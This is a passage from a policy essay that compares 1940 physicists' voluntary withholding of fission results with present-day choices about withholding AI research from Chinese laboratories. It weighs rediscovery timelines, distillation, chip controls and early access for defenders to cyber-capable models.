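Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already organising a remedy through the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors asking them to let a committee see papers on fission before printing them. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, that editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small subcommittee and told the editors whether to publish. According to Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning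 uranium, and left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The arrangement was voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945, but the committee soon had little to do because, as Smyth notes, war work absorbed most physicists and reduced the flow of papers to almost nothing. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from this kind of silence that the Americans were hiding something. The committee is therefore good evidence that scientists can censor themselves for a year or two, but weaker evidence about whether they could do so for a decade without the government employing most of them.

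Breit also promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), one of the papers on the discovery of plutonium, reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941. The journal printed it five years later with a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles to press in 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Withholding delayed the credit Seaborg and McMillan received, but they still shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

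### The graphite measurement

The best-known result that physicists kept secret in 1940 was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water, but nobody knew whether it would absorb too many neutrons until Anderson and Fermi found in spring 1940 that carbon absorbed very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed after Pegram, who had allowed publication the year before, made the same request.

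In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made his own measurement and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a moderator. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the standard account, in which Bothe found that neutrons spread only about 35 centimetres through graphite, when the correct distance was about 50. Germany abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

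Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures neutrons.

| Material | Absorption, corrected |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| American graphite made for the first reactor | 4.1 |
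| Siemens graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 |

Bothe was right that his graphite was unsuitable, but he blamed the carbon when much of the neutron absorption came from traces of boron. To measure the impurities, he had burned a sample and tested the ash, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi's test of ash from American graphite two weeks earlier had missed much of the boron for the same reason. If Fermi had published his figure for carbon, the Germans would have seen that something was wrong with their sample, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months anyway.

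A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing the highest wartime priority. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke. Klaus Gottstein gives a broader reason to doubt that the secret mattered much. He says the Germans ended their bomb effort because it looked too expensive and too slow to help win the war.

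Park and colleagues make the stronger case, because they explain why a German physicist with the right number would still have lacked the right graphite. Earlier knowledge might have started the search for boron sooner, but it seems unlikely to have produced a reactor in time. Pegram could not have known any of this in 1940. Keeping the number secret was a sensible decision even if it changed nothing, because it required little of Columbia and might have prevented enormous harm.

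### Why the second attempt worked

The failed plan of 1939 also included the journals and the dated manuscripts, so these alone cannot explain the success of 1940. Breit's contribution was to have the journals check everyone's papers. A pact among physicists who recognised the danger would have missed McMillan and Abelson, who did not know their result was dangerous, but a committee that read every relevant paper could have stopped its publication.

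The war mattered more. It silenced the British, French and German groups before Breit's committee existed, and by June 1940 members of the Paris team were escaping to England. The Soviet Union was still publishing, but few other groups remained whose papers could make American silence pointless. The war also made publishing seem more harmful and credit seem less urgent. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had a position in a national scientific body, while Szilard had no job in early 1939. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

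Rivalry with Germany discouraged the physicists from publishing, because a paper on plutonium would have helped Germany catch up, whereas rivalry in the earlier stag hunt made publication more tempting. The physicists also never needed Germany's cooperation. Germany kept its own fission work secret, and the laboratory that published against the physicists' wishes was a friendly one in Paris.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

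People who worry about the risks of advanced AI have studied this history for lessons. Katja Grace wrote a 72-page study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on those risks (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Ord (2022) compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of "a nearby land", which offers useful hints but not a map.

Some of these hints apply well to AI research. Like Fermi and Szilard, AI researchers disagree about whether a danger is real before anyone can demonstrate it. They can publish one harmless-looking part of a dangerous method, as McMillan and Abelson did, and others can put such parts together, as the students who rebuilt GPT-2 showed. The French refusal suggests that a laboratory asking for restraint should first find out how many others actually have the result, and send its request through someone the recipient already trusts.

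Breit's method would be much harder to apply to AI research. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. AI researchers post papers on preprint servers, which distribute work before any journal has reviewed it, and companies announce results on their own blogs. A committee would need the cooperation of these sites and of the sites that host code and models, including those abroad. If one site refused a paper, its author could post it on another within minutes.

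The incentives in AI are different too. Most of the physicists worked at universities and wanted credit, which a dated manuscript could preserve. An AI start-up wants customers and investors now, and credit in five years won't pay its staff. Germany also had no reason to give its reactor research away, whereas Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release open weights.

The graphite episode also shows how much releasing a model's weights differs from publishing a scientific paper. A physicist who read about plutonium still needed tonnes of uranium and very pure graphite. Similarly, someone who reads a paper on a training method still needs the computing power to apply it, whereas someone who downloads the weights gets a model that is already trained.

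## Whether China's AI progress depends on research published in the United States

A common objection to withholding AI research in the United States is that China makes it pointless. The argument has three steps:

1. Chinese laboratories will reach the same result anyway.
2. American restraint therefore prevents nothing.
3. Restraint also costs the United States its leading position, because American researchers give up the benefits of publishing while Chinese researchers carry on.

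Restraint can still be useful even if China will eventually reach the same result, because a delay may help defenders. If the aim is to keep a method from criminals, restraint can also work when a Chinese laboratory discovers the method but doesn't release it. However, Chinese laboratories often release what they discover. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

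### Who thinks restraint is futile

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping methods secret gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up that way. But he said in the same interview that the American ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's real problem.

Americans also disagree about whether the export controls on chips work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called them a failure in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told a House committee that the controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run (Chan, 2026).

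Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that China will not inevitably keep up, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs. According to Anthropic, those in China who call export controls futile are mainly officials and state media, while executives at Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Both Anthropic and the executives have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with these laboratories and the executives want the chips.

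Another argument for restraint is that publishing gives American results to China. This assumes that Chinese laboratories would *not* soon get the result by themselves, which is the opposite of the first step above. Both assumptions cannot be true of the same result, but they could be true of different ones. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that other countries have research laboratories too, but they were discussing weaknesses in common cryptography, which any strong group might find. When Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of relying on American innovations in its policy paper *2028*, it is discussing the most advanced models, which few groups can afford to build.

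### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies made every leading AI model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, according to an index of capabilities that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If the gap were years, it would be hard to claim that Chinese laboratories will soon reach every American result.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model solves the task with probability

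1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results and converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

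| Source | Comparison | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models from any country, early 2026 | 4 months on average |

Other estimates of the gap are smaller. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its figure is more reliable. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match an American one, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

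Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Models half a year apart can still have similar scores on easy tests, because the best models get nearly everything right. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. On a task that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

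The gap also varies by subject. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

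American laboratories have disclosed much less about their methods since 2023. If Chinese laboratories had depended mainly on American papers, they should have fallen further behind, but CAISI's 2026 estimates put the lag at eight and six months, close to the earlier average of seven. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Chinese companies also spent more, gained experience and distilled American models in those years, which could have made up for what they no longer learned from papers.

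### Why citations cannot settle the question

Direct collaboration between the two countries is fairly rare. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that about 3% had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. But Chinese researchers can read American papers without co-writing them, so joint papers reflect only a small part of the knowledge that publication transfers.

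Chinese AI papers certainly cite American ones, but a citation shows only that the citing researchers knew about the paper. Suppose an American laboratory publishes a training method in March. One Chinese group, which had nearly finished developing the same method, publishes in April and cites the American paper. A second group also cites it, but would have needed two more years without it. The two citations count equally, although the American paper made almost no difference to the first group. Citation counts also miss influence that is never written about, such as when an engineer copies a setting from an American paper into a product.

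A better study would compare how quickly Chinese laboratories match published and withheld American results, though this could still mislead because laboratories tend to withhold their most valuable results, which may also be the hardest to reproduce. A fixed embargo, like the six months that Google DeepMind reportedly imposed on some papers, would make a fairer test. Researchers could check how often a Chinese group had reached the same result before the embargo ended. They would need dated internal records from both sides, which nobody outside the AI companies has. Weart had such records for nuclear physics and could show that groups in four countries had independently reached the idea of a reactor.

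### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 comes closest to a natural experiment. In September 2024 the company released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, and that both more training and longer reasoning improved the results. It did not publish the method and hid the models' full reasoning from users.

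On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a paper explaining its training. R1 came 130 days after o1-mini and 34 days after Epoch AI's date for the full o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored about 139, between o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143.

OpenAI's decision to withhold its method after the September release delayed DeepSeek by at most 130 days, and probably less, because DeepSeek would have needed time to apply the method even if it had been published. OpenAI's total lead was longer, since it had the method for some time before announcing the models.

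DeepSeek described the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before o1 was released. The algorithm simplified one that OpenAI had published in 2017, so DeepSeek used OpenAI's published work even though it evidently did not need the unpublished work from 2024. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of R1's reasoning, because users could not see o1's full reasoning.

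R1 may also be unrepresentative, since people remember it because it was a fast replication. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a counterexample, at least as of summer 2026. Anthropic disclosed the model's hacking ability in April, so by July Chinese laboratories had known for three months that such a model was possible, but none had released one. That month CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 on the browser benchmark and GLM-5.2 at 21, and Kimi K3 remained well behind the leading American models.

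### Code and open weights

American open-weight models used to be important to Chinese researchers. According to The Deep View, WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were key to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions at one conference.

Chinese laboratories have less reason to use Llama now, because Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken it in popularity and China has several other strong open models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index. Two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released an open Qwen model that scored about 145. The margins of error overlap, but Chinese laboratories clearly had a domestic base model that was about as good, so withholding an American model of this standard would have deprived them of very little.

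If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its strongest closed model, Chinese laboratories could run it the same day, eliminating a lag of several months. They could also modify it and train their own models on its outputs without the risk that the company would detect them and block their accounts.

### Distillation and theft

A laboratory can obtain some of an American model's abilities even if the developer publishes nothing. In a process called distillation, it sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have done this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, because Anthropic does not allow them to use its models. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's laboratories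 depend on.

For these abilities, distillation is a substitute for publication. An American laboratory that withholds a paper but sells access to the model may only change how a rival learns from it. But distillation doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model. A laboratory that copies good answers to coding questions still has to work out for itself how to build the next model, and it must already have a competent model to train.

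Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. Kimi K3's weak results on hacking support this view. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for this weakness. American companies may block so many requests for working attacks that the copied answers include few of them. Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

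Theft can give a laboratory information that it couldn't get through distillation. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. Keeping a method secret gives little protection if an employee can copy the files. But theft also undermines the argument that restraint is futile, because a laboratory that steals a result has not shown that it could have produced the result independently. Better security might preserve the lead that publication would give away. How much Chinese laboratories have gained from theft is unknown, since victims may not notice it or may prefer not to report it.

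### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change employers or countries. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. They extended the study to seven papers and 356 researchers in an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University.

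Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution, and most of those were now in China. The authors who had worked in the United States averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the study. Of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers, just 10 had verifiably worked only in China, so DeepSeek's core team may have more foreign experience than its staff as a whole.

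Zegart and Johnston conclude that China now trains leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States. Their data support this, at least for one company, but do not cover what these researchers read. A graduate of a Chinese university who has never left the country may have learned the subject largely from American papers. The study shows that if American laboratories stopped publishing, Chinese laboratories would have people able to work on the same problems, including some who learned American methods in person.

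### China's own research and the American use of it

Chinese laboratories have also contributed their own methods, and Chan describes several, most of which save computing power. DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another) that needs less computing and memory on long texts, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another form, which lets a model handle up to a million tokens at much lower cost. It also trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with very low-precision numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run.

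Americans use this work too. WIRED found Qwen models in more than 60 conference papers with American authors. Airbnb's chief executive says its customer service system relies heavily on Qwen, and Chan reports that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese models. Ending the exchange would therefore deprive American researchers of useful methods and models as well. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models to themselves.

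China's dependence on American research is hard to measure because ideas move in both directions. A Chinese laboratory may, for example, adopt an American improvement to a Chinese method that was itself based on an American paper. If American publication had stopped in 2023, Chinese laboratories would have lost some ideas from abroad but would still have had one another's papers, whereas the leading American companies no longer provide such papers to their competitors.

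### Chips and knowledge

Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips limits China's AI progress more than a lack of knowledge does. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also says that Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by smuggling American chips or renting them in other countries.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also lists an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is roughly a third of China's total, which would make that total about 2 million H100 equivalents. That would be about 12% of the world total, which Stanford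 HAI puts at 17.1 million.

Chinese start-ups have far less computing power than the country's largest companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet despite a shortage of chips, Z.ai's model was only about six months behind the best American ones in 2026. Chan attributes such results to a mixture of efficient methods, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. He also warns that export controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market before 2023, but Chinese chips had 41% of it in 2025.

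Some papers are of little use to a laboratory that can't get enough chips, so publishing them hardly matters. An example is a paper showing that a model improves with ten times as much computing.

Others argue that the chip shortage makes published research more valuable to China. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace chips, because laboratories need many experiments to find them and every experiment takes computing power. A laboratory that reads a published result can skip those experiments. Suppose that finding a method takes 100 experiments. A laboratory that can run ten a week finds it in 10 weeks, while one with a tenth of the chips needs 100 weeks. If the first laboratory publishes the method, the second can repeat the successful experiment in a week and save almost two years.

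These numbers are invented and probably exaggerated. To develop R1, for example, DeepSeek didn't have to try everything that OpenAI had tried, because o1 had already shown that the general approach worked and DeepSeek had a suitable algorithm. The hypothetical example still shows that a laboratory short of chips would benefit most from papers that report the results of expensive experiments in enough detail to make repeating them unnecessary.

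### Which results China needs from American papers

Chinese laboratories don't need new American papers to build good language models, train them to reason or make them cheaper to run. They have done all three, and have given American researchers efficiency methods to copy. They also don't need American open-weight models that are no better than those Alibaba or Moonshot already offers. If an American laboratory withholds a result of this kind only to keep it from China, the futility argument is right.

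It is much less certain that Chinese laboratories could soon reproduce the results of the largest and most expensive experiments, such as which mixtures of data work best and how to train reliably on very large numbers of chips. American companies rarely publish these details, yet Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of them without overtaking them. Missing knowledge could be part of the reason they remain behind, or the shortage of chips could explain all of it.

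It is also uncertain whether China's progress in advanced hacking depends on American research. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind an American model that was on public sale, but both it and Kimi K3 were far behind the strongest American models at writing attacks. A paper explaining how to train a model to write attacks might help Chinese laboratories considerably, and because they often release their models' weights, it could soon help criminals too. The claim that China will develop the same capabilities anyway is weakest here, at least over a period of months.

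American laboratories may want China to depend on their safety research. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. American papers on how to test models and make them refuse such questions could reduce the danger from Chinese models, if the papers don't also teach readers how to remove the safeguards.

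## How much time withholding buys

The main argument against calling withholding futile is that it gives defenders time, even if a rival eventually reaches the same result. This works only if attackers go without the result for longer than defenders take to build and spread a defence.

### A model of rediscovery

Suppose that m outside groups are capable of finding a withheld result. Each finds it at a constant rate r, so its chance of success next week is the same however long it has been looking, and no group's progress affects another's. The expected delay before the first rediscovery is then

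1 / (m × r)

and the chance that nobody has found the result by the end of a defence period D is

exp(−m × r × D)

A group with a 50% chance of success within a year has an r of about 0.69 per year. The table applies this to a fix that takes six months. The last column gives the average share of systems that defenders have repaired when a rival finds the result or the six months end, whichever comes first, assuming a steady pace of repair.

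| Outside groups | Expected delay | Chance that the fix finishes in time | Average share of systems repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 71% | 85% |
| 2 | 9 months | 50% | 72% |
| 5 | 3.5 months | 18% | 48% |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 3% | 28% |

The expected delays slightly overstate the typical delay, because a few very long waits raise the average. Half the time, a single rival needs less than a year. A delay too short for defenders to repair every system can still help. With five rivals, they probably won't finish in time, but on average they will have repaired almost half the systems, and they can start with the ones that matter most.

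The chance of finishing in time depends only on the product of m, r and D, so halving the time a fix takes helps as much as halving the number of rivals. With one rival and six months to finish a fix, defenders have a 71% chance. To have the same chance with five rivals, they would need to finish in about five weeks. An American laboratory has little influence over how many foreign groups work on a problem, but it can help software companies write patches faster.

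A group that rediscovers a result may also keep quiet about it. If each of five rivals has only a 20% chance of publishing the result once it finds it, there is a 74% chance that the result is still unpublished after six months. This helps keep the result from criminals who read papers, but it doesn't protect against a rival, which can use the result as soon as it finds it.

### Why rivals tend to arrive together

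A laboratory has to estimate r, the chance that a rival finds the result within a year. Having just found the result itself is evidence that r is higher than average. Suppose that half of all results are ripe, meaning that any capable group has a 90% chance of finding them within a year, and that the other half are obscure, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, but a laboratory finds ripe results nine times as often as obscure ones, so a result it found this year is 90% likely to be ripe. The chance that a six-month fix finishes ahead of one rival is then 38%, compared with 71% if r were 50% for every result. With five rivals, it is 8% instead of 18%.

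Competing groups share many of the conditions that make a result possible. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and get stronger models at about the same time. If a new generation of models allows one laboratory to make a discovery, it probably allows others to make it too.

Historical data suggest that some discoveries are easier to duplicate than others. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched for groups of important papers that had displaced the same earlier work, as when Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated a result of Kurt Gödel's. If every discovery were equally easy to duplicate, the number of duplicates would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large clusters are very rare. Instead, a few discoveries had far more duplicates than that distribution predicts. Displacing the same paper is only an indirect sign of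 making the same discovery, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three other collections of multiple discoveries, including two that earlier scholars had compiled by hand.

News that a result exists shortens the delay further, because rivals move people and computing power to the problem. If the news doubles each rival's rate, the chance of finishing a six-month fix in time falls from 71% to 50% with one rival, and from 18% to 3% with five. A laboratory may have to accept some of this loss, because few defenders will start an expensive repair without a warning.

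### Evidence on leaks and simultaneous discovery

Rivals can also learn a secret without rediscovering it. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technology leaked. Within 12 to 18 months, competitors generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new one worked. Competitors could presumably buy some of those products and take them apart, so an unpublished research result might stay secret longer.

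Rivals can get a withheld result through a leak as well as by rediscovering it, so leaks shorten the delay. If one rival has a 50% chance each year of finding the result independently, the expected delay is 17 months. If the secret also leaks after a year on average, the expected delay falls to 7 months, and the chance of completing a six-month fix before the rival has the result falls from 71% to 43%.

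Even published results take time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag between one American firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it was 3.3 years. For technology, the most common lag was 4.8 years. AI moves much faster. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1.

Independent discovery is rarer than famous examples suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a chance of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out the structures of 2.9% of proteins. Among American patents, the figure was at most about 0.02%.

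Clancy calculates that if the chance of rediscovery is 2–3% a year, an idea that its discoverer abandons will more likely than not still be unfound after 20 years. At 10% a year, which may be more realistic for important ideas, the chance that it is still unfound falls to 12%. These rates cover all outside groups together, so even 10% is far below the 50% per group in the table above.

This should not reassure a laboratory much, because dangerous AI results are not a random sample of science. Several rich companies are looking for ways to make models better at programming, and the same methods may make those models better at hacking. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Withholding should delay rivals longest when a result is surprising and few others are looking for it. Clancy likewise thinks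 that discoveries are least likely to have a second discoverer when their importance becomes clear only afterwards.

Rediscovery also seems to take longer when scientific communities lose contact. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart every year. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. American and Chinese AI researchers read each other's papers and compete on the same benchmarks, so the rivalry between their countries doesn't yet cause this kind of delay.

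There are few measurements for AI itself. The students who copied GPT-2 did so about six months after OpenAI announced it. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched the performance of GPT-3, a 2020 model, for a tenth of the price, but others may have matched it earlier at a higher price. OpenAI had already announced both models, so rivals might take longer to match a result kept completely secret. These figures also leave out the time OpenAI had each model before announcing it.

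### How falling costs add rivals

The number of groups that can reproduce a result grows over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to cheaper computing and to better algorithms that need less of it. Both make a given level of performance cheaper, so more groups can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. They also give a developer that keeps spending the same amount a better model, which the paper calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, and can stay ahead while the older abilities spread.

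According to the paper, the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing required every nine months. Together, these trends imply that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. Actual training costs fell at a similar pace. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop by a factor of about 3.8 a year, and Mosaic's figure for GPT-3 implies about 3.2. If costs keep falling by a factor of 3.6 a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $28 million in a year, $8 million in two years and $2 million in three.

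This makes the early months of a delay the safest. Suppose that one outside group can afford to look for the result during the first six months, and five can during the next six. A defence that takes a year to build then has about a 13% chance of being ready before a rival finds the result, compared with 50% if there were one rival throughout. Waiting six months to start work on the defence therefore uses up the safest part of the delay.

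Withholding methods can slow the fall in costs, because most of that fall comes from better algorithms. If outsiders had cheaper chips but no new algorithms, the $100 million model would still cost $50 million after two years, instead of $8 million. This comparison exaggerates the effect of withholding, because outsiders also develop their own algorithms, as Chinese laboratories have. Pilz and colleagues note that when leading developers keep advances secret, those advances spread mainly through leaks and parallel work.

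The paper defines the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious groups. Releasing a model's weights ends this period immediately. The paper recommends that leading developers tell governments what they find, so that society can prepare. These developers may also be able to use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This is less promising in biology, where even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse model.

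### Early access for defenders

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the vendor privately and gives it a fixed time, usually 90 days, to ship a patch before publishing the details. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is undermining this arrangement. Attackers with AI can find the same flaw themselves, and they can now turn a published patch into an attack in hours instead of days or weeks.

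In their model, the decision falls to a laboratory that builds an AI model capable of finding many flaws, rather than to a researcher who finds one. The laboratory can release the AI model to everyone, withhold it from everyone (an embargo), or give it to defenders first and to the public after a chosen number of weeks. A defender then races to fix the same flaws that an attacker is trying to exploit. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch.

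Each weekly attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. With Mythos Preview, the estimated probability is 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an attack. A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so finding a flaw and then writing an attack takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. The next table applies the same calculation to a single flaw and leaves out the route through the patch. The older model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

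| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use the older model) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker is ahead when both sides have the same model, old or new, and the patch comes first only when defenders have a better one. In the full version, with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Across four successive model releases, a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimates.

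Landolt and colleagues got these probabilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. The best length for the head start also depends on what a week of delay costs the laboratory. There are no public data on this, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. The 168-day figure is therefore not a reliable guide for an actual release. The advantage of giving defenders access first is more credible, because it follows from the fact that repairing a system takes more steps than attacking it.

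Likewise, a laboratory that withholds a research method from everyone has imposed an embargo, which gives defenders only time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was closer to the recommended policy because it gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used that access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public could use the model.

The model leaves out competition between laboratories. If one outside group has a 50% chance each year of building an equivalent AI model, a 168-day head start has a 73% chance of lasting its full length. With five such groups, the chance is 20%.

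### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the official standards for them.

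On 5 December the two companies confirmed that the NSA's warning referred to their discoveries. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

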